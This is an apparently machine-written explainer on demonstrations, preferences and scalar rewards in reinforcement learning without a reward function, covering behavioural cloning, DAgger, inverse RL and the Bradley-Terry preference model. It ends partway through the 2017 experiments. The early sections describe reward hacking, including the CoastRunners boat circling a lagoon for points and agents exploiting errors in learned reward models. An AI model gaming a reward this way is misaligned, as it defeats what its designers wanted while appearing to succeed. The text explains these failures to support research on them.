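# Demonstrations, preferences and scalar rewards: comparing forms of human feedback for reinforcement learning without a reward function

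## Teaching an agent when no reward function is given

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Normally a programmer supplies the rule that computes this reward. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the rule, but plenty of people could do the task or tell a good attempt from a bad one. Human feedback can then replace the rule. A person may perform the task so that the program can copy it (a demonstration), say which of two attempts is better (a trajectory preference), or give an attempt a number (a scalar reward). These forms of feedback differ in how good the program can become, how much they help it find good behaviour to begin with, and how much human time and computation they require.

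### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment: a video game, a simulated robot body, a kitchen. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and takes an action $a_t$, such as a motor movement or a keystroke. The rule by which it picks its next action is its policy. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. Simpler systems look only at the latest observation. A policy running in an environment produces a trajectory,

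$$\tau = (o_1, a_1), (o_2, a_2), \ldots, (o_T, a_T),$$

and a short piece of a trajectory is a segment.

A reward function $r$ assigns a number, the reward, to each step. The sum of the rewards over a trajectory or segment is its return, and the agent tries to learn a policy with a high expected return. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

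Maximising return is hard even when the reward function is clear. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) illustrates this with chess. The natural reward function gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so the agent gets no information until the game ends. It then faces the credit assignment problem of working out which of its moves were responsible for the result.

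### Why a reward function may be missing

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but no sensor directly measures whether a table is clean. A programmer could instead reward the robot for reducing the number of objects its camera detects on the table, but then it could score well by sweeping the crockery onto the floor. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a true reward function might not exist where people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent standards, as in matters of taste.

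OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known case of a reward gone wrong. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which people try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would go with a good race. The agent found a lagoon off the main course where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a reward signal through behaviour the person did not want.

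Because rewards like the one in chess come so late, designers often reward the agent for intermediate steps as well, a practice known as reward shaping. The targets in the boat race worked in much the same way. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, class the race as shaping gone wrong, since shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward equals the change in some measure of how promising the agent's situation is, such as the distance it has covered along the track. Leaving discounting aside, a boat that circles back to where it began then earns a total of zero, because its gains and losses cancel. The targets instead gave a new reward each time they reappeared, with no offsetting losses, so a boat looping through three of them earned rewards for as long as it kept circling.

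The designer discovered the loophole only after training, from the agent's behavior. This one game would be easy to fix, but an agent working in a kitchen would have many more loopholes to exploit than one steering a boat in a game. Clark and Amodei suggested, among other remedies, that people could demonstrate the task or evaluate the agent's attempts.

### Three forms of feedback

A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces to show how the task should be done. The person controls the agent by keyboard, joystick or remote control, or sometimes by moving a robot's arm by hand. In the 2011 paper *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone had 16 undergraduates teach agents two simple control tasks, one of them driving an underpowered car up a hill. When demonstrating, a student pressed J to accelerate left and L to accelerate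 right, and the computer stored each situation with the action the student took. This record doesn't label actions as good or bad, so learning from it relies on the assumption that the demonstrator was doing roughly what the task requires.

A person giving a trajectory preference only watches the agent. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then saw two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The contractor could choose either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. The system discarded the pairs that the contractor declined to compare and stored each of the others as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$, where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the segments shown in the two clips and the label $\mu$ puts all its weight on the chosen segment or splits it evenly for a tie. The label does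 not record how much better the chosen segment was.

A scalar reward is a number that a person gives to an action, a segment or a whole trajectory. A number chosen from a fixed scale, such as one to five, is usually called a rating. The computer stores the behaviour with its number. The students in the 2011 study gave numbers as well as demonstrations. They pressed one key to reward the agent and another to punish it, and faster pressing counted as stronger feedback. This kind of training also needs a rule for interpreting silence. The students were told that giving no feedback meant the recent behaviour was neutral. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) called the original version of the same method TAMER. That version skipped the update whenever the trainer was silent, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention or left.

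If the OpenAI researchers had used human feedback instead of the game's score, a demonstrator would have driven the boat to the finish. Someone comparing clips would presumably have preferred a boat following the course to one circling in a lagoon, and someone giving numerical ratings would have rated the circling lower.

The forms also differ in timing. People usually record demonstrations before training starts, but give preferences and scalar rewards during training, on whatever the agent is currently doing. This matters in the boat race because a demonstrator has no reason to visit the lagoon, so the recording would contain nothing about it, while a person watching the agent would see the circling as soon as it starts. This timing is customary but isn't required, and researchers also train on fixed collections of trajectories that people have compared or rated in advance.

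A scalar reward from a person is easily confused with the reward that an environment or a program computes, because both are single numbers. Knox and Stone kept the two apart by calling the person's signal "human reinforcement". When a chess-playing agent blunders away its queen, the environment's reward for that move is 0, and the −1 for losing arrives when the game ends, perhaps thirty moves later. A chess player who is watching can mark the move as bad at once, because she foresees where it leads. Her number is therefore closer to a forecast of the return than to the reward for a single step, and an agent that added up such numbers over a whole game would count the same consequences many times.

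Knox and Stone (2010) describe the human signal as rich in information but flawed, because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. They call the environment's reward poor in information but flawless, meaning only that it cannot be wrong because it defines optimal behaviour, as the score in CoastRunners did.

### Training the policy directly or through a reward model

Demonstrations, scalar rewards and preferences can each train a policy directly. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded observation. A person's numerical scores can go straight into a reinforcement-learning algorithm as if they were rewards from the environment. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), for a long time hardly anyone trained policies directly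 from preferences, until the fine-tuning of language models revived interest in the approach.

The other route uses a reward model, a learned function $\hat r$ that predicts reward from the feedback and replaces the missing reward function. The agent then learns by trial and error to maximise the predicted reward. With demonstrations, inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. With preferences, Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. The policy acted in the environment and improved its predicted return, a person compared pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories, and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons collected so far. TAMER falls between the two routes because it fits a model to the trainer's numerical feedback, but the agent takes the action with the highest predicted number rather than maximising a sum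 over future steps.

The main argument for learning a reward model first is that it saves human time. Christiano and colleagues note that many systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and a person would have to work full-time for about half a year to supply the reward for a thousand hours of play. A reward model can score all of that experience after a person has judged a small sample. Leike and colleagues add that learning a reward model separates what the agent should achieve from how to achieve it. If the agent misbehaves, engineers can check whether the reward model is mistaken or the policy is merely bad at maximising it, and they can switch to a better learning algorithm without collecting the feedback again.

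The drawback is that the agent, like the boat in the lagoon, now maximises an approximation of what the designer wants. It can exploit any situation where the reward model wrongly predicts a high reward. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest correcting the model with further feedback, which a designer can collect only if people are still watching the agent.

### Four properties to compare

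The performance ceiling of a form of feedback is the best performance an agent can be expected to reach by learning from it. In practice, the question is usually whether the agent can outperform the person who taught it.

Suitability for exploration concerns how the agent reaches that level. An agent learns only from situations it reaches, and to reach new ones it has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. Trying actions at random is not enough in some tasks. In a game where scoring the first point takes a long chain of correct moves, for example, random key presses almost never score it. A form of feedback suits exploration to the extent that it leads the agent to the situations it needs to learn from.

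Communication efficiency is the amount of useful information about the task that a person conveys per unit of time. This information can be measured in bits, as in information theory. A plain choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, however long the person spent watching them. A demonstration may contain thousands of recorded actions but convey much less useful information than that number suggests, because most of the actions were predictable from earlier ones.

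Turning the feedback into a policy takes computation, which includes the agent's practice in the environment and any training of a reward model. A method may need more computation but less human time, for example by replacing an hour of a person's work with days of simulated practice.

None of these depends only on the form of feedback. The same demonstrations may lead to a different performance ceiling when a policy copies them than when an algorithm infers a reward function from them and optimises it.

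Measuring a ceiling also requires a standard of success, which a task without a reward function lacks. Researchers usually choose tasks that do have a reward function, hide it from the agent, and use it afterwards to grade the result. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) also used the hidden game score to provide the feedback in most of its experiments, with a program instead of a person choosing whichever clip had earned more points. Unlike a person, the program makes no errors from tiredness or from misreading a clip. These experiments are therefore better evidence about ceilings and exploration than about what a real person can convey in an hour.

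### Where the comparison came from

For a long time, demonstrations, human-delivered rewards and preferences were studied separately. Research on imitation had its own methods, including inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000. Research on human-delivered reward borrowed from animal training. Some early systems taught tricks to robotic and simulated dogs with the equivalent of a trainer's clicker. Cobot, a software agent in the online text world LambdaMOO, adapted its behaviour to rewards from the people it met there. Preference-based reinforcement learning came later, and Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. That same year, Knox, Taylor and Stone compared demonstrations with human reward in what they called a pilot study, and remarked that there were few guidelines, if any, on when to use which.

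These lines of research came together in 2017 and 2018, largely through researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper by Christiano and colleagues, a joint project of the two laboratories, mainly contributed scale by extending learning from human comparisons to deep neural networks and to far more complex tasks than earlier work had attempted. A year later Ibarz and colleagues, also from both laboratories, gave a single agent demonstrations at the start and preferences during training. They combined the two because, they argued, imitation limits an agent to roughly human performance, while preferences guide exploration poorly and convey little information per hour of human time.

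In the same year, Everitt, Lea and Hutter observed in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) that the two kinds of evidence are similar, since a person who takes one action over another can be read as preferring the future that follows from it. Preferences have since become so dominant that, as Metz and colleagues complain, many people use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as if it meant learning from pairwise comparisons. The other forms remain in use. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) lists demonstrations, preferences, scalar evaluations and ratings as sources for learning a reward function.

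## Learning from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions, is simpler and takes less computation than inferring a reward function from them, but small copying errors can grow into large ones over a long task.

### Behavioural cloning

To clone a demonstrator, the programmer first cuts the recordings into separate pairs $(o, a)$ of an observation and the action the person took, ignoring their order. The next step is to fit a policy $\pi_\theta$, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, that predicts the action from the observation. If the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, the policy outputs a probability for each, and training minimises the log loss

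$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(o,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o).$$

A pair adds about 0.1 to this sum if the policy gave the person's action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, programmers often minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions instead. The agent never has to practise in the environment.

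Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, taught a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A human expert supplied the correct joystick position, between −1 and 1, for each image of the game. The program shrank each image to 25 by 19 pixels and learned a linear formula for calculating the joystick position from the pixel colours. It applied this formula five times a second.

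Language model developers also use this method, which they call supervised fine-tuning. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) treat the prompt plus the answer so far as the observation, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. If the prompt asks for the colour of the sky and a person has written "The color of the sky is blue", the first training pair matches the prompt with "The", the second matches the prompt plus "The" with "color", and so on.

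### How small errors compound

Supervised learning normally assumes that a system will face the same kind of inputs in use as in training. A cloned policy breaks this assumption because its own actions determine what it observes next. *Imitation Learning*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a self-driving car trained on an expert who always stays in the middle of the lane. If the car drifts slightly to the left, its view of the road is missing from its training data. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the expert's data.

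Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage grows at most with the square of the task's length. Suppose that a task lasts $T$ steps, that each step has a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1, and that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator at step $t$, in the situations the demonstrator reaches at that step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all $T$ steps. The argument has three steps.

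1. Until its first mistake, the cloned policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is in a situation the demonstrator would have reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.
2. After the first mistake the training data may offer no guidance. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1 where the demonstrator would have paid 0. At most $T$ steps remain, so the extra cost is at most $T$.
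3. Multiplying the probability by the cost and adding up over all the steps gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \, T \;=\; T^2 \varepsilon.$$

If mistakes did not affect later observations, the expected number of mistakes would be only $T\varepsilon$, or one mistake in 100 steps at an error rate of 0.01. The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100 in this case, which is the most mistakes any policy could make in 100 steps, so it gives no information about this particular policy. The bound is informative only when $T$ is smaller than $1/\varepsilon$. A lap in the kart experiment took roughly 1,000 steps, so the error rate would have to be below about one in a thousand for the bound to be useful.

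The true cost can be well below the bound and still far above $T\varepsilon$. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. The program is wrong 1 percent of the time when the previous item is correct. When it relies on its own earlier predictions, the formula for this example gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items. For small error rates, the number of mistakes grows with $T^2$, so no one can improve the bound without further assumptions.

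More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In the kart experiment, Ross and colleagues found that the cloned policy fell off the track as often after training on many laps as on a few, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and showed little about recovering from a mistake. They saw the same failure in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of how to get out.

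### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' solution was to have the expert label the situations that the learner gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts with ordinary cloning. The learner then performs the task with its current policy, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner encountered, and the programmer adds these pairs to the data and retrains the policy on all the data so far. These rounds repeat until the policy is good enough. In early rounds, the expert may take control some of the time, because the learner would otherwise fill the data with situations that a better policy would never lead to.

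The extra cost now grows in proportion to $T$ if the expert can recover from mistakes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learner acts for the first $k$ steps and the expert does the rest. Increasing $k$ by one changes one action, which adds at most $u$ to the total cost if it is wrong. As $k$ goes from 0 to $T$, the probabilities of a wrong action add up to $T\varepsilon$, so the total extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 0.01, 100 steps and $u = 3$, it is at most 3. But if the road runs along a cliff, one wrong turn may make every later step costly. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is $T^2\varepsilon$ again.

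After 15 rounds of training in the kart game, each adding one lap of data, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the best version got about 3,000 units into stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and it learned to free itself from obstacles. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, a paper from August 2026, still calls DAgger a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

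DAgger requires more work from the expert than cloning does. The kart expert had to supply the right joystick position for images from a kart that was not following the expert's steering, without feeling the effect of any correction. The expert must also be available in every round. According to the course notes, this is realistic when the expert is a program in a simulator but often impractical when the expert is a person.

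### When cloning does better than the old bound

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the main theoretical argument for methods like DAgger. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that it overstates how many demonstrations cloning requires as tasks get longer. The older analysis first bounds the error per step, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ demonstrations, and then multiplies it by $T^2$. By this analysis, the number of demonstrations has to grow with $T^2$ to keep the total loss fixed.

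Foster and colleagues instead looked at the probability $\rho$ that the cloned policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a trajectory. Without a departure nothing is lost, so the expected loss is at most $\rho$ times the largest possible return, $R_{\max}$. They proved that training with the log loss makes $\rho$ itself shrink in proportion to $1/n$, with no extra factor for the length of the task. If the learner chooses among $|\Pi|$ policies, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

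$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8 R_{\max}\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ and $J(\hat\pi)$ are the expected returns of the demonstrator and the cloned policy. When each step can earn up to 1, $R_{\max}$ equals $T$ and the loss grows only linearly with length. When the total is capped whatever the length, as with a single point for winning, it doesn't grow at all. The earlier bound remains correct, because it starts from a given error rate per step. The new result shows that log-loss training reaches a low error over whole trajectories with fewer demonstrations than the old analysis suggested.

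The result requires that the expert is deterministic, always acting the same way in the same situation, and that the learner can represent the expert's policy. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do, because otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the length of the task. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can do better in general, even if the expert labels every situation the learner reaches. DAgger can still help in particular cases, for example when the expert's early behaviour is hard to copy but the resulting mistakes are easy to correct later.

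Human demonstrators are unlikely to meet the first condition. For experts who vary their actions, the upper bound on the loss shrinks only with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$, unless each action has little effect on the return.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments, cloning did not get noticeably worse with task length on a simulated walking robot or on the Atari game Beamrider. In both tasks, the demonstrators were trained neural networks and each learner had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so the second condition held by design. On a third task, closing brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested learners that could not fully represent their expert. The learners'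 losses compounded strongly with length under cloning and less under DAgger, which suggests that the mismatch between learner and expert matters more than a shortage of demonstrations.

Cloning is harder for robots that move continuously. A cloned steering angle almost never exactly matches the demonstrator's, so counting mismatched actions is useless, and a small difference in angle can grow at every step. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that in some of these tasks errors grow exponentially with length, whatever the learning procedure. A common remedy is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before choosing again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the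 error of ordinary cloning can grow as $2^T$, and that predicting the demonstrator's actions from earlier observations, as chunking does, reduces this growth.

### Inferring a reward function

In its basic form, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator scores at least as well as any alternative:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[R(\tau)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[R(\tau)\right] \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

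where $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$ under the candidate reward function. Infinitely many reward functions satisfy this, including one that gives zero for everything, so the algorithm needs a further rule for choosing among them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes two. Maximum-margin methods look for a reward function under which the demonstration beats the alternatives by as much as possible, which works well when one candidate is clearly best. Maximum-entropy methods turn the constraint into a probability.

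Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the second approach. It assumes that a demonstrator is exponentially more likely to choose a trajectory the higher its return:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{R_\theta(\tau)}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R_\theta(\tau')}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters of the reward function, and $Z$ is the sum of the same exponential over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a taxi driver can take one of two routes, with returns of −10 and −12. The better route is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely, so the driver takes it 88 percent of the time. A driver who sometimes takes the worse route is therefore consistent with this model but would violate the strict constraint. The name comes from how the distribution is chosen. Of all the distributions that match the demonstrations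 on certain average features, such as the number of turns, it has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least beyond those averages. When chance also affects the outcome, the formula includes the probability of the environment's transitions in each trajectory, as *X-MEN* (2022) explains.

To fit the model, the algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The log-probability of a demonstration is $R_\theta(\tau) - \log Z$. Raising the reward for everything the driver did increases the first term, but it also increases $Z$ if the same reward applies to other trajectories. In effect, each update raises the reward for what the driver did and lowers it for what the current model predicts, until the two agree on average. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) fitted such a model to the route choices of more than 25 taxi drivers over more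 than 100,000 miles. They used it to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a trip already under way.

Behavioral cloning with the log loss trains a policy to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains, for language models, that inverse reinforcement learning keeps this objective but also requires the policy to be the best one for some reward function. That reward function can then guide the agent in situations that no demonstration covers.

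$Z$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over all possible sequences of actions. With only four actions and 100 steps, there are about $10^{60}$ of them. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) calls estimating $Z$ the main computational challenge of the approach.

### Adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation avoids the sum by comparing the demonstrations with samples of the agent's own behaviour. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two apart. Given an observation and an action, the discriminator outputs a probability $D(o,a)$ that the pair came from the demonstrator. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes training as a loop. The agent acts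 in the environment, the discriminator learns from the new behaviour alongside the demonstrations, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy to maximise a reward such as

$$r(o,a) = -\ln\bigl(1 - D(o,a)\bigr).$$

If the discriminator assigns a 90 percent probability that an action is the demonstrator's, the agent receives a reward of 2.3. At 10 percent, the reward is 0.1. If the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the best the discriminator can do is output 0.5 every time, so all actions earn the same reward.

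This lets the agent learn from its mistakes without an expert available to correct them. A kart drifting towards the edge of the track would get a low reward, because the demonstrator was rarely there, and could learn by trial and error which actions bring it back. However, the agent must practise in the environment, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this turns the relatively easy problem of imitation into repeatedly solving the hard problem of reinforcement learning. The learned reward may also differ from what the demonstrator wanted. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that it can reproduce the expert's behaviour without being the true reward.

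### What the demonstrator must be able to do

All these methods need a demonstrator who can perform the task through a body and interface that the agent can copy. For cloning, the recording must contain actions that the agent itself can take. A film of a person walking does not show what forces a robot's motors should apply, and the robot's legs may have different joints. The simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments takes six continuous control signals at every step. A trained network could supply these signals to demonstrate walking, but even a person who walks well would find it very hard to do so with a joystick.

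The agent must also be able to observe the information the demonstrator relied on. The planner that provided the Super Mario Bros. demonstrations could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of its moves exactly, while the learner had only features of the screen and of its own recent actions. When the expert can distinguish two situations that look the same to the learner, the learner will sometimes choose the wrong action, however well it imitates.

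### Rewards from written answers

The interface is less of a problem for language models, since people and models both produce text. But a written answer usually leaves out the thinking that led to it. If a model writes out its reasoning first, many lines of reasoning could lead to the expert's answer, and cloning would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that infers a reward from the expert's answers alone. A language model writes its reasoning and then an answer. The same model also acts as a critic, which compares this answer with the expert's and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for picking correctly, and the answering model earns one when the critic picks its answer by mistake. A tie can give each a partial reward. No person compares the two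 answers or checks whether the model's answer is correct.

A test of RARO used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 2.0 percent of the puzzles before training, 40.7 percent after cloning the expert's answers, and 54.4 percent after RARO. Reinforcement learning with a program that checked each answer reached 57.7 percent. The RARO model learned to try combinations and go back when they failed, which the cloned model did not do.

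RARO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on harder mathematics problems from 44.2 percent to 57.5 percent. Cloning lowered the score to 42.3 percent, and training with an answer checker raised it to 66.2 percent. Poetry has no such checker, so Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the models' poems with the experts' poems. GPT-5 preferred the RARO model's poem to the expert's in 25.0 percent of cases, and the cloned model's in 5.9 percent. The mathematics results are stronger evidence, because GPT-5's judgments of poems may differ from a human reader's.

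A critic can also learn to recognise the expert's style instead of good reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, guarded against this when they learned a reward from experts' written reasoning. They inserted errors into some of the expert texts and labelled the altered texts as bad examples, and they labelled the model's own texts as good when the final answer matched the expert's. Their method beat cloning in seven of nine combinations of model and test. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 70.1 percent with cloning and 85.8 percent with their method when the critic judged each solution once, at the end. Scoring every token separately reduced the result to 38.4 percent, which they attributed to noise in the reward from the critic's many small errors.

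*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is the reference answer as its only reward. In these methods a large network produces the reward, so no one can directly see which qualities of a response raise it. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, instead learned a reward that is an explicit function of a few features of each response, so a developer can inspect it. Training on this reward improved models whether or not they had first cloned the demonstrations.

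## Learning from trajectory preferences

A person comparing two clips only has to recognise good behaviour, not produce it. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips, which would be very hard to demonstrate with a joystick.

### The training loop

The agent begins with a randomly initialised neural network, so its first movements are close to random. A person compares pairs of segments from this behaviour, the reward model learns from the choices, and the policy learns from the reward model. The system then draws new pairs from the updated policy's behaviour.

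New pairs are necessary because the early ones show only clumsy behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies.

The system was also designed to select informative pairs for people to compare. It trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers, generated ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This was only a rough way to find informative pairs, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

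### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from a choice, the system needs a formula that connects choices to rewards. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the predicted return of a segment, the sum of $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ over its steps. The predicted probability that a person prefers segment 1 is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

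The probability that the person prefers one segment depends only on the difference between the two segments' returns. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the same exponential, but it has to sum over every trajectory the demonstrator could have chosen. Here the person chooses between two segments, so the sum has only two terms.

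The reward model's parameters should make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Training therefore minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \bigl[\, \mu_1 \log p + \mu_2 \log (1-p) \,\bigr],$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers segment 1, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the weights that the label puts on segments 1 and 2.

Suppose the model predicts returns of 2 for segment 1 and 1 for segment 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers segment 1 is then $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. If the person chooses segment 1, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If they choose segment 2, the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training makes a larger correction. A tie gives a loss of 0.81, which the model can reduce to 0.69 by predicting equal returns.

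Each correction raises the predicted return of the chosen clip and lowers that of the other. A single choice doesn't show which moment in the clip led to it. The model can learn this only from many comparisons, as some events keep appearing in the clips people choose and others in the clips they reject.

Some versions of the formula multiply the difference in returns by a rationality coefficient $\beta$, which describes how reliably a person's choices follow the reward they have in mind. With $\beta = 3$, the probability in the example rises to 0.95, and with $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so researchers often leave $\beta$ at 1 and let training determine the scale of the reward model's outputs.

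People also make mistakes unrelated to how close the two segments are, such as pressing the wrong key. Under the plain formula, choosing a segment whose return is lower by 10 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and a loss of 10, so one mistake could distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which gives any choice a probability of at least 5 percent and a loss of at most 3.

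### An arbitrary zero point

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every step raises the return of a $k$-step segment by $kc$. If both segments have $k$ steps, the additions cancel:

$$(\hat R(\sigma^1) + kc) - (\hat R(\sigma^2) + kc) = \hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2).$$

Adding $c = 10$ to the reward at every step of two 25-step segments raises their returns from 2 and 1 to 252 and 251, but the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is still 0.73. People therefore can't establish whether an ordinary step is worth −1, 0 or 10, however many comparisons they make. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero and scaled them to a fixed standard deviation before training the policy.

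Adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless if every attempt has the same number of steps, because it changes every trajectory's total by the same amount. It can reverse the goal if the agent's actions affect when the attempt ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Arriving in 5 steps earns −5 and arriving in 20 earns −20, so the agent does best by arriving quickly. If every step is worth 2 more, the totals become 5 and 20, and the agent does best by never arriving.

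Christiano and colleagues made every attempt at a task the same length. When a robot fell over, for example, it received a penalty and the attempt continued. They did this because ending the attempt early would have given the agent a hint about the task that did not come from human feedback. Fixing the length also made the arbitrary zero point of the learned reward harmless.

### The 2017 experiments

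The main experiments used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, all with hidden reward functions. The researchers compared training on contractors' choices, on choices by a program that always picked the segment with the higher true reward, and on the true reward itself. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, which added up to between 30 minutes and five hours per task.

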